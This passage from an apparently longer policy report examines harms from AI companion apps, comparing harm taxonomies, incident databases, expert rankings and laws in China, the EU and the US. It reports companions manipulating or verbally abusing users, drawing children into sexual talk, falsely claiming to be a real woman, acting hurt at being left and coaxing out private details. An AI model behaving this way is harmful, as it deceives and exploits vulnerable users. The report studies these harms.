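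There is no public evidence that adults have done this through companions. Regulators have concentrated on what the companions say to children. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four providers, Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi, to explain how they had protected children during the previous three months (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). Many of the parents whose Reddit posts Berkane and colleagues collected were also concerned about what companions say to children.

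A chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversation can cause some of the same harm as a groomer, including shame and a habit of secrecy. But it cannot meet the child in person, and there may be no offender for the police to find. The responsibility lies with the company that made or published it. Counting such conversations as grooming by adults would exaggerate the evidence of adult grooming and could distract from the harm caused by chatbots.

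For left-behind children, the most plausible danger is that a stranger will use leaked records like Bondu's to assume a false identity, such as a friend of the child's mother. A child used to a toy that remembers everything may not find it odd that a new friend already knows her grandmother's name.

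## How the harms are classified

A harm taxonomy is a fixed set of categories that lets people count harms and compare them. For example, if a stranger uses leaked toy records to pose as a friend of a child's mother, the case could be classified as a privacy harm, manipulation or grooming, and a taxonomy settles which in advance. Without a taxonomy, people can use the same word for different problems. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A regulator who counted both as privacy harms would learn little about companion apps.

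Taxonomies also help people design tests. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) describes an evaluation framework whose designers began with five guidelines on risks to children, from the American Psychological Association and two child-safety groups. They then searched two databases of AI incidents for risks the guidelines had missed. That search matters because a developer who works from a list will not test for risks it omits.

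The category also affects who has to act. Recording Wati's case as a scam that took her savings makes it a problem for the police and her bank, whereas recording it as a company exposing her messages makes it a problem for that company.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The broadest scheme is the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere built from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier lists. They sort each risk twice, by cause and by effect.

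The coder records three parts of a risk's cause: whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. Each part also has an "other" option. For the first part, "other" includes risks that arise from the interaction between a person and an AI.

Harms from companions often involve both human decisions and AI behavior, so the coding can depend on which the coder considers first. Thongbue Wongbandue, for example, died after falling on his way to meet Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie. A coder who starts with the chatbot's claim to be a real woman would enter "AI" and "post-deployment". One who starts with Meta's earlier decision not to require accuracy would enter "human" and probably "pre-deployment". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies such cases.

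The effects fall into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Five subdomains cover most of what can go wrong with a companion.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI systems that leak or infer sensitive information | An app works out Wati's religion from her messages |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that give outsiders access or control | Bondu's open control panel |
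| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People using AI to gain an advantage over others | A fraudster has AI write as a fellow carer |
| 5.1 Over-reliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI, and emotional or material dependence on it | Wati asks Mbak Rini about a medicine and checks with nobody |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | People handing key decisions to AI | Wati lets Mbak Rini decide whether she leaves her employer |

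Subdomain 5.1 covers more than its title suggests. Its definition includes harm from malicious actors who exploit a user's trust to manipulate her or harvest information, and harm from using AI in a critical situation, such as a medical emergency. Loss of privacy, fraud and bad safety advice can therefore all count as over-reliance, so the main harms from companions overlap under this definition.

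The overlap makes sense because trust in a companion can lead to all of these harms, but it makes them harder to count. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the repository's makers assigned each risk to the single most relevant domain, even though the domains can overlap. If coders also assign each incident to one domain and file every scam under 4.3, over-reliance will look rarer than it is.

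### Schemes made for companions

The repository covers harms ranging from plagiarism to pandemics, so it includes little detail about relationships with chatbots. Several research groups have made more detailed classifications, each with a different starting point.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, classified what the companion does. They collected six years of public posts from a Reddit forum for Replika users and extracted the text from users' screenshots, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. They found harmful behaviour by the AI in 29.3 per cent of this material and sorted it into six categories:

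- relational transgression, meaning wrongs like those between human partners, such as manipulation
- harassment
- verbal abuse
- self-harm
- misinformation and disinformation
- privacy violations

They also gave the AI one of four roles in each harmful interaction: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. The role depends on how much the AI initiated the harmful behaviour and how directly it took part. A companion that insults a user without provocation is a perpetrator, while one that goes along with a user's own plan to hurt himself has a lesser role. The distinction helps assign responsibility, because a developer may need a different remedy for a chatbot that starts harmful behaviour than for one that agrees too readily.

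The 29.3 per cent figure does not measure the share of all Replika conversations that are harmful, because people chose which exchanges to post and are more likely to share a shocking reply than a dull one. The posts also end in March 2023, so they predate the models companions use today. The figure cannot be compared with the rate of relational harm that Nguyen and colleagues found, because they counted bad outcomes for users, while Zhang and colleagues counted bad conduct by the AI.

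*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) starts from the companion's design. It links causes, such as commercial incentives or training that rewards engagement, to traits of the companion, and those traits to harms such as deception or reduced autonomy. It analyses four traits in detail: the relationship has no natural end, the maker can withdraw the product, the companion acts anxious about being left, and it makes users feel protective towards it. It covers fourteen other traits more briefly.

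Some Replika users have felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions. Knox and colleagues contrast these companions with Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. A neglected Tamagotchi died, upsetting its young owner, but one that was well cared for could find a partner and leave. A companion whose story included a happy departure might be easier to give up.

Knox and colleagues say a companion harms a person if she ends up worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison holds developers to a stricter standard, because Mbak Rini could comfort Wati for a year and still harm her if a safer design would have comforted her equally well. Knox and colleagues drew their traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and they present the links between causes, traits and harms as hypotheses. Researchers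 can use the scheme to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how often any of these harms occurs.

*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, 2026) proposes five categories of harm to children: data harvesting and privacy, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence through compulsive use. It bases the categories on child development. For example, young children readily treat objects as alive, and teenagers have a strong drive to attach to their peers. In one study it cites, 65 per cent of children aged six to ten believed an AI assistant could be a friend, and 41 per cent believed it could be trusted with a secret.

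They also describe how a company could profit from these tendencies. A trusted gaming companion could learn when a child is most likely to buy something, or the company could start charging once the child is attached. Their article, a short opinion piece in a medical journal, presents the framework as preliminary. It mentions the risk of security breaches only in a sentence about stored data.

Berkane and colleagues started with these categories when they coded Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, but found them hard to use for counting and kept only privacy unchanged. They dropped overtrust as too generic and merged attachment with dependence because coders struggled to separate the two. They moved manipulation into a new category for harmful content and advice, and widened sexual interactions to include other material unsuitable for children, such as violence. They also added categories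 for excessive agreement with the user and for AI replacing human contact.

The original framework can still be useful to a doctor, who can ask a child what she believes about her chatbot, whereas a coder has only the text of a post. Berkane and colleagues also had to create their own categories for benefits, because they found no existing set for young users. Someone who counts only risks could record that a boy confides in a chatbot every night, but not that it helps him.

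### One leak and one fraud under each scheme

An invented case shows how much the choice of classification scheme matters. Mbak Rini's maker leaves a database open, and a man copies Wati's chats. He uses them to pose as Sari, the false friend from the romance-baiting example, who now claims to come from the district next to Wati's. Five weeks later, Wati loses $800 in his fake trading app. She tells nobody, because the police might read the chats and learn about the weekend job her permit forbids.

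In the MIT repository, the open database belongs under 2.2 and the exposed messages under 2.1, both with a human, unintentional cause. The theft had a human, intentional cause and fits 4.3, whose examples include impersonating a trusted person for money. However, 4.3 covers people who *use AI systems* to gain an advantage. If the man typed every message himself, a strict coder could exclude the fraud, even though it succeeded because of an AI companion's records.

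Subdomain 5.1 fits in part, since a malicious actor profited from what Wati had confided. But she shared the information because she trusted Mbak Rini and lost the money because she trusted Sari. A coder who could enter only one subdomain would probably choose fraud, and the statistics would then omit the leak.

The categories from Zhang and colleagues hardly apply, because the companion listened and sympathised, and the harm happened in a different conversation with a person. The case would fit better if Mbak Rini had pressed Wati for secrets or falsely promised that nobody else would see them.

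Under Knox and colleagues' scheme, Wati suffered deception and a loss of resources. She may also form fewer friendships if she now distrusts every stranger from home. A companion that deleted old messages would have given the man less information to use, so comparison with that design counts against the maker. However, none of the four traits that Knox and colleagues analyse in detail explains the leak, and they discuss privacy only where it interacts with companionship.

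Wati is too old for the framework by Radesky and colleagues. If she were 15, the stored chats would fall under data harvesting and privacy, but none of the five categories covers theft by an outsider.

| Scheme | What it captures in this case | What it misses | Culture, legal status and power over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | The leak, the fraud and the cause of each | The connection between them, if a coder enters one subdomain | Covers unequal performance across groups, and workers' dependence on employers where AI creates it; no category for legal status |
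| Zhang and colleagues | Any pressure or false promise from the companion | The leak and the theft | No category for any of them |
| Knox and colleagues | Deception, lost money and careless design | The leak as a harm in itself | Includes injustice and unequal well-being, but not the user's legal status |
| Radesky and colleagues | Stored data and the risk of a breach, for under-18s | The theft, and all adults | Considers the user's age and development |
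| Nguyen and colleagues (Taxonomy of Relational Risks) | What Wati confided in the companion | The leak and the theft, which happened outside the chat | Based on English-speaking adults |

The last column contains little because a list of harms has no natural place for the facts that explain how they happened. The man picked Sari's home district because he knew Wati's, and Wati kept quiet because of her permit. These facts are not harms, but they explain why the fraud worked and why he got away with it.

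The MIT repository comes closest to covering these harms. Its subdomain on unequal performance would cover a companion that misses emergencies in some languages. Another subdomain mentions exploitative dependence between workers and employers, but only when AI use creates it, so it would not cover Wati's dependence on her employer, which began before she used the app.

A better record would describe the victim's situation separately rather than add more categories of harm. It would state her language, whether someone else controls her right to stay in the country, who can read her phone, and whether she can complain safely. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) similarly argues that any standard format for describing risks should at least include the situation and context in which harm might occur.

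Such records could expose a victim again if a public database listed her home district, employer and permit problem. In the earlier example, a few details were enough to single out one domestic worker among 240,000. The database's editors would have to publish only broad categories and keep the details private, or not collect them at all.

### Incidents compared with lists of risks

Rao and colleagues used the MIT categories to compare the risks that concern researchers and developers with incidents that have happened. They took 869 incidents up to January 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from media reports. They used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository to represent researchers' concerns, and 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the documents that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face, to represent developers' concerns.

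| Category | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 per cent of incidents. Part of the reason developers don't mention these harms may be that someone who publishes a general language model may not know that another company will use it to build a companion that plays an older sister, or that a criminal will use it to build one that plays a lover. In addition, about 85 per cent of the model cards with a section on risk contained no substantive information in it, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled.

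The privacy figures suggest that researchers' attention matched incidents more closely for leaks of sensitive information than for attacks on AI systems. Researchers gave the two equal weight, at 6 per cent each, but leaks made up 7 per cent of incidents and attacks only 1 per cent. A case like Wati's could be classified as either a leak or an attack.

The low share for over-reliance is harder to interpret. The harm could be rare, or it could seldom produce an event that a newspaper would report. Nobody can say exactly when Wati stopped seeing the women at the station, whereas a leak has a date and a scam involves a sum of money. Rao and colleagues make the same point about slow social harms and think researchers' attention to over-reliance is justified.

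*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into a larger and more recent collection of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 43 per cent involved malicious actors and misuse, a higher share than Rao and colleagues found. About two-thirds of the incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor groups news reports automatically, and Rao and colleagues did not use it, so the higher share does not show that misuse doubled after their study.

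Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models assign the risk types, and the models agreed almost perfectly on a sample that both coded. This suggests the coding was consistent, but both models could assign only one risk type per incident, so they could agree that Wati's case was fraud without recording the leak.

In the study, the category "over-reliance and unsafe use" covers both driver-assistance systems and chatbots. Tesla warned investors about such risks from its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap left those from their chatbots largely undisclosed. A rise in "over-reliance" incidents could therefore come from drivers who trust their cars too much. Readers would have to check the individual cases to learn about companions.

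Companies add little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with the company's reports to the American securities regulator. In half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident, and companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves. American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which does not include one carer's lost savings.

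### How experts ranked the risks

In a Delphi study, experts rate the same items over several rounds, seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons before they revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists in AI risk, using the repository's 24 subdomains. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when they rated severity over the next five years.

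The experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only for subjects they knew well. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture.

The scale's design supports the latter explanation, at least for companions. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and civil rights, but none of them was for loneliness, distress or damaged relationships. An expert who believed that companions would make millions of people emotionally dependent had no obvious place to record that concern.

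The financial levels also measure totals. A loss below $10,000 is "negligible", so Wati's $800 would fall in the lowest level. If 100,000 carers each lost $800, the total of $80 million would reach the middle level, "substantial". A single bank that lost $80 million would get the same rating, although it could absorb the loss far more easily than the carers could.

The experts agreed more about who would be harmed and who should act. They judged users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible for addressing it. They placed most responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. By that reasoning, a company could not answer Wati's complaint by saying she should have been more careful about what she told Mbak Rini.

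These are informed opinions, but of the 211 experts who gave their region, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia and two from Africa. Few of them had probably seen first-hand how losing a job and a permit on the same day affects someone. A panel that included labour organisers, migrants' charities and teachers from rural schools might rank the risks differently.

### Why some victims never enter the records

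Before Wati's case can appear in an incident database, she has to realise that someone defrauded her and that he learned her secrets from the app. She then has to tell someone who will act on it. A journalist has to consider the story worth publishing, and a contributor or a program has to find the article and recognise that AI was involved.

Differences at each step multiply, so they can produce a much larger difference in the count. Suppose that 1,000 office workers in an English-speaking country and 1,000 live-in carers suffer the same harm. Among the office workers, 50 per cent recognise the harm, 20 per cent of those complain, and the press reports 5 per cent of the complaints. The database gains five entries (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05). Among the carers, 30 per cent recognise the harm, 4 per cent of those complain, and the press reports 1 per cent of the complaints. The expected number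 of entries is 0.12 (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.04 × 0.01), so the database will most likely contain none from this group.

These rates are invented, but there is good reason to expect an error in this direction. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The conditions that make people vulnerable, such as fear of losing a permit, also keep them out of these databases. The international press is also unlikely to cover harm to a user of a small app in a regional dialect.

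Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or continuing episode once, so a recorded incident may give little indication of how many people were harmed. The exposure of more than 400,000 companion users' messages in 2025 counts as one incident, as does the death of one man on his way to meet a chatbot.

Multiplying the recorded cases by a standard factor cannot close the gap, because nobody knows the real rates and a count of zero would stay zero. The absence of records also does not prove that a large hidden harm exists, since many of these workers and children may never have used a companion. Confidential surveys and the case files of migrants' hotlines, charities and child helplines would be better sources, because people can describe their troubles there without first making them public.

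## What safeguards and laws require

Several safeguards could have interrupted the fraud in which Wati lost $800. The company behind Mbak Rini could have secured its database, or deleted Wati's old chats before anyone copied them. An identity check might have exposed Sari. When Wati first mentioned the trading app, the companion could have told her to call one of her real sisters before she paid. Each measure addresses only one step of the fraud, so a law that requires just one may change very little.

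### Keeping less data, and keeping it on the phone

Deleting old messages limits what a leak or a sale can expose. If Wati sends 40 messages a day, a company that keeps them for a year holds 14,600, and one that keeps them for 30 days holds 1,200. Deletion protects her less if the software has already copied important facts, such as her home district and weekend job, into a profile. Similarly, Bondu deleted the audio from its toys on schedule but kept the transcripts. A company that is serious about storing less also has to let profile entries expire, and let Wati see and delete them.

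Deleting a companion's memories can also be dangerous. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives the example of a child who tells a companion about suicidal thoughts one evening. If the system no longer had that conversation the next day, it could miss vital context. One compromise would be to keep a short list of safety facts, such as an allergy, a recent crisis and a person who is safe to call, and delete complaints and gossip after a month.

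If the language model runs on the phone, messages need never reach the company, so a breach or bankruptcy sale there cannot expose them. This does not protect Wati from an employer who knows the passcode, and it may increase that risk because the whole record is now on the phone in her room. She would need notifications that display no text and a separate lock for the app. Phones also run smaller models, which may judge emergencies less reliably. In a mixed design, the memory stays on the phone and the app sends the company only the few lines needed for the next reply. The company can still read those lines, and Wati cannot check whether it deletes them as promised.

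### Noticing dependence and finding a person

An app can look for dependence without anyone reading the chats. It can count hours of use, late nights and days without a break, then show a warning when the pattern changes. But most users are not over-reliant, so even a fairly good detector's warnings are usually mistaken. Suppose 500 of an app's 10,000 users are over-reliant, and the detector finds 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It would send 400 correct warnings and 950 mistaken ones, so only about 30 per cent of the people warned would be over-reliant.

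That error rate is acceptable for sending a friendly message but not for locking an account or calling someone's family. Reading the text as well might reduce the errors, although the models Nguyen and colleagues tested missed the clearest signs.

The warning also needs to direct users to other people. In the student trial, only texting a real person eased loneliness. This suggests that "three carers from Banyumas meet at the station on Sunday" would be a more useful prompt than "take a break", though the trial did not test prompts.

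Referral for safety decisions is meant to shorten the time between a user's question and help from someone who can act on it. For Wati, a proper referral is a Taipei phone number where somebody speaks Indonesian at eleven at night. Referral can still fail after a question reaches people, as it did in the ASHABot trial, where most forwarded questions never got an agreed reply. A fair test of a companion's referrals would measure how many users reach a person who understands them, and how quickly, because counting how often the app displays a phone number would not detect failures like the one in that trial.

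### Checking who is speaking

Content filters failed against the friendly stage of romance-baiting, so proof of identity is the more obvious defence. A service can confirm that a human controls an account, but Safeer Koorimannil was human, and so were the gig workers on the dating apps that Anthropic investigated. Wati needs to know whether Sari is a carer in Kaohsiung. A service could check that with a work permit, but it would have to collect the permits of thousands of honest migrants. Asking somebody from the village Sari claims to come from is free and may work better.

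Tampering with a genuine companion calls for different measures. Developers can digitally sign the companion's standing instructions so the app can detect and reject unapproved versions. They can also forbid every persona from recommending where to send money. Because this rule targets the last step of the fraud, it works even when nobody has noticed the earlier steps, and a tester can check it in an afternoon.

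Limits on kinship personas affect how much users trust the companion. The best evidence for them is still the Rajasthan study of peer and official voices by Wadhwa and colleagues. A narrow limit would let the Mbak Rini persona keep calling Wati *dhik* but bar it from falsely claiming to have taken the same medicine. On health, money and law, the app would drop the persona and give a plain answer with its source. The Rajasthan study compared fixed voices, so a trial would have to test whether a companion could change voice halfway through a conversation without annoying people.

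### China's Interim Measures

China has gone furthest in turning such ideas into binding rules. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains all 32 articles.

China's rules on AI companions cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The boundary is unclear for a study assistant that slowly becomes a confidant. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* observes that the rules leave much of this judgement to the companies.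 It also reports that the three leading companies removed their custom personas, which many users mourned, and kept their general assistants.

| Harm | What the Measures require of providers |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Encrypt chats and control access to them; give them to third parties only with consent or a legal basis; let users copy and delete them; never generate content that coaxes out private information |
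| Emotional dependence | Never indulge users so far that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer; remind those who seem dependent that they are talking to AI; stop when a user asks to leave |
| Manipulation | Never use psychological manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests |
| Crisis or major financial loss | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help; in extreme cases, step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

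The ban on coaxing out private information addresses the kind of chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built, but an inspector would struggle to tell such a chatbot from a companion that asks how the user's day went.

The central rule for minors is that providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, virtual relative or similar intimate relationship, even with parental consent. Other companions need a parent's or guardian's consent if the child is under 14. A plush toy that plays a big brother from the next village would therefore be illegal in China, as would a chatbot that imitates a child's absent mother. A talking rabbit that did not claim to be family could be lawful with consent. The Measures do not treat companionship as bad in itself, and they encourage companies to develop AI for child care, elderly companionship and support for particular groups.

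Providers must build a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block characters and restrict spending.

Article 18 of China's rules on AI companions requires a reminder for every two hours of continuous use, whether or not the user shows signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the reminder to such signs. Counting only continuous use weakens the safeguard, because a person could spend four hours with a companion in eight half-hour sessions and never see the reminder.

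The Measures require providers to ask every user for their age and for details such as a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must contact that person if the user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major loss of property. The second condition covers fraud, so if a user tells a companion that she has just sent her savings to a trading app and cannot get them out, the provider must help her and alert her contact. The Measures make no exception for a contact who is the source of the danger, such as an abusive uncle or an employer.

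A provider must carry out a safety assessment and file it with the provincial regulator when it launches a service, adds companion features, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must do the same if there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The assessment covers crisis handling, training data, time spent, users' ages, complaints, and protections for minors and older people. Just Security points out that it has no separate category for dependence, which would show up only indirectly, for instance through hours of use. App stores must check that an app has the required paperwork before they list it.

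Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). Fines can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Without such harm, a service with 100,000 monthly users would pay at most one yuan per user. Regulators can also order the service to close, which is a far stronger threat.

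### What changed for older users

The draft Measures were stricter about older people than the final text. The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with particular ties to them, and told providers to guide older users to name an emergency contact. Article 15 of the final Measures contains neither rule, but requires guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help.

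Older people keep the emergency contact protection because providers must now ask users of every age for one, but they have lost the ban on companions that imitate relatives. A widow may take comfort from a companion with her husband's manner, and Just Security describes users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives. But a fraudster could easily use a companion that imitates an old woman's son to take her savings.

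The agencies dropped two other safeguards. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user announced a suicide attempt, whereas the final text requires the provider to intervene but not necessarily through a person. The draft also required every provider to have a system against telecoms fraud. The final version is tougher in other respects. It added the fines, and its ban on virtual relatives and partners replaced a rule that would have let guardians approve emotional companionship for minors.

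Age remains the main test of who gets extra protection. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for sorting vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding mental condition. This would help a depressed 30-year-old, but the app would have to collect more sensitive data to assess her mental health. The added criterion would still miss a healthy carer who is vulnerable because she knows nobody and depends on one household for her permit.

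### Europe's proposed KIDS Act

The European Union has no law in force specifically for AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, list general laws that may apply, including the AI Act and the data protection regulation, under which Italy fined Replika's maker. According to Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, the AI Act was due from 2 August 2026 to require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

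The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. It will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and they can change it first. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid designs that simulate personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. They could not, by default, carry information from a minor's earlier conversations into later ones, except where safety requires it. They would also have to assess risks before launch. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not turn on automatically or be displayed prominently.

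The memory rule is the boldest of these because it removes the feature that does the most to make a chatbot feel like a friend. It also reduces what a leak can expose, if companies delete the data they are no longer allowed to use.

The proposed EU Kids Act would let children under 13 use AI companions only through tools that a parent enables and controls, while generally barring them from holding social media accounts. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions this difference, citing a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16 per cent regularly used AI companions. Among those in that age group who used any generative AI, 14 per cent confided in it. Only 32 per cent of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children, and 42 per cent said they had no support at all. Relying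 on parental tools would therefore place a heavy burden on these parents.

LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that penalties could reach 6 per cent of global annual revenue, and describes the duties as falling on very large platforms. This conflicts with Roeingh's account, in which micro and small companies are exempt from one duty, monitoring after launch. That exemption would be pointless if Article 14 covered only very large platforms. Small firms' duties matter for cultural tailoring because a companion in a regional dialect is likely to come from a small firm, and dependence develops after launch.

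### American state and federal law

American states have focused on suicide, sexual content and disclosure. California's SB 243 requires companion operators to tell users they are talking to AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm. For users known to be minors, operators must also provide a reminder every three hours to take a break and have safeguards against sexually explicit material. New York's S3008C requires companions to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

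Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 go further for minors by banning specific manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which the companion acts abandoned. Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Rule on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | All ages, with extra rules for minors and older users | Bans inducing it, for everyone |
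| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Minors | Would ban designs likely to create it |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All ages, with extra rules for known minors | None in general; breaks for known minors |
| New York S3008C | In force since November 2025 | All ages | None in general |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Bans some tactics, for minors only |

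Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit their chatbots' effects on children. Just Security reports that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action by the summer of 2026. The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a Senate bill, states in its findings that one third of teenagers have chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

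### Duties, bans and doubts

Some want to hold companies responsible. Galissaire argues that the systems' designers should bear most of the responsibility, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that the KIDS Act reverses the burden of proof, so platforms must show they are safe. A general duty of care would extend this principle to adults by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to any user. A recall power would let regulators withdraw dangerous companions, as they can withdraw toys with faulty batteries.

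Recalling a companion is harder on its users than recalling a toy. When the Chinese rule took effect, Doubao and Qwen users had only ten days' notice before the personas closed. Smaller apps kept running, so some people may have moved to services with fewer safeguards. A sensible recall order would require a longer wind-down and give users a copy of their chats and an offer of human support.

A second group objects to age checks and bans. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation told The New York Times that age verification was no "silver bullet" and would raise privacy problems. CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, warned that records of ages, identities and family links would attract criminals. The leaks described earlier make this warning credible, although the industry has an interest in making it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that France's Constitutional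 Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, partly because the legislature had not provided the privacy safeguards that age checks needed.

These critics also have a point about access. In Galissaire's survey, 50 per cent of regular companion users reported negative emotions every week, compared with 38 per cent of teenagers in general. Companions may have caused some of that unhappiness, or unhappy teenagers may have sought them out. If they did seek them out, a ban would take away a confidant without replacing it. Age checks can also shut out adults such as Wati, who is 26 but can't show her passport because her employer keeps it in a locked drawer.

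The third dispute is whether a law can define dependence at all. Roeingh asks when ordinary attachment becomes dependence, and notes that a chatbot can feel like a friend just by being agreeable and attentive, even if it never calls itself one. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Just Security supports regulating dependence but concedes that what is harmless comfort for one person can be dependency for another. Even the category of "companion" is contested, since the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating companions from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy.

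Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by banning specific conduct, as Oregon and Washington have done. A tester can easily check, for example, whether a companion begs a child not to log off. But a ban on listed tactics would not cover the steady, moderate warmth that created the most attachment in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. A trial like that can show which version of a chatbot makes people more attached, even if nobody can say on which night Wati became dependent. A regulator could require the largest providers to run such trials and act on the results. Small firms could not afford them and would have to follow simpler conduct rules instead.

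### A boy on his grandmother's account

Jun, a hypothetical nine-year-old, lives with his grandmother in a Hunan village while his mother works in Guangdong. He uses an AI companion on his grandmother's phone. She registered the account with her own identity number, so the company's records list the user as a 66-year-old woman. Just Security reports that Chinese minors get around real-name checks this way.

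The safeguards for all users still apply to Jun. The app has to tell him that he is talking to AI, remind him of the time after two hours, let him leave and keep his chats from third parties. He may not, however, understand a written pop-up. The Measures let providers give the two-hour reminder in conversation, which would suit a child better, but do not require them to use the persona's dialect.

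The ban on virtual relatives and the consent requirement legally apply to Jun, but the app will enforce neither if it relies on its false record of the user. It could also offer him an imitation of his mother, since she is the account holder's daughter and the final Measures allow imitations of relatives for older users. The draft Measures would have prohibited that persona even if the record were correct.

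As a second safeguard, the Measures require providers to take effective steps to identify minors. A user who talks about his third-grade teacher and calls the persona "Mum" is not hard to identify as a child, but practice may lag behind the requirement. Under its July 2026 privacy policy, Maoxiang, the app to which ByteDance sent its persona users, "may" require age verification, and otherwise leaves it to the user or a guardian to turn on minor mode. Once that mode is on, the app offers only a homework helper and teachers of physics, English and classical Chinese, so Jun would lose his mother persona overnight.

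Emergency alerts could also identify the wrong person. If his grandmother named her daughter, his mother, as the contact, an alert about his crisis would tell his mother that his grandmother was in danger.

The KIDS Act would protect a child on a shared phone better than California's extra rules for minors, at least at first. Its duties apply by default unless age assurance has shown that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). A boy in a Romanian village whose mother worked in Italy would therefore get a minor's protections on any account that nobody had verified, but he would lose them if his grandmother had once proved her age on it. California's extra rules depend on the operator knowing that the user is a minor, so he would probably lack their protection from the start.

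### A worker whose app comes from a third country

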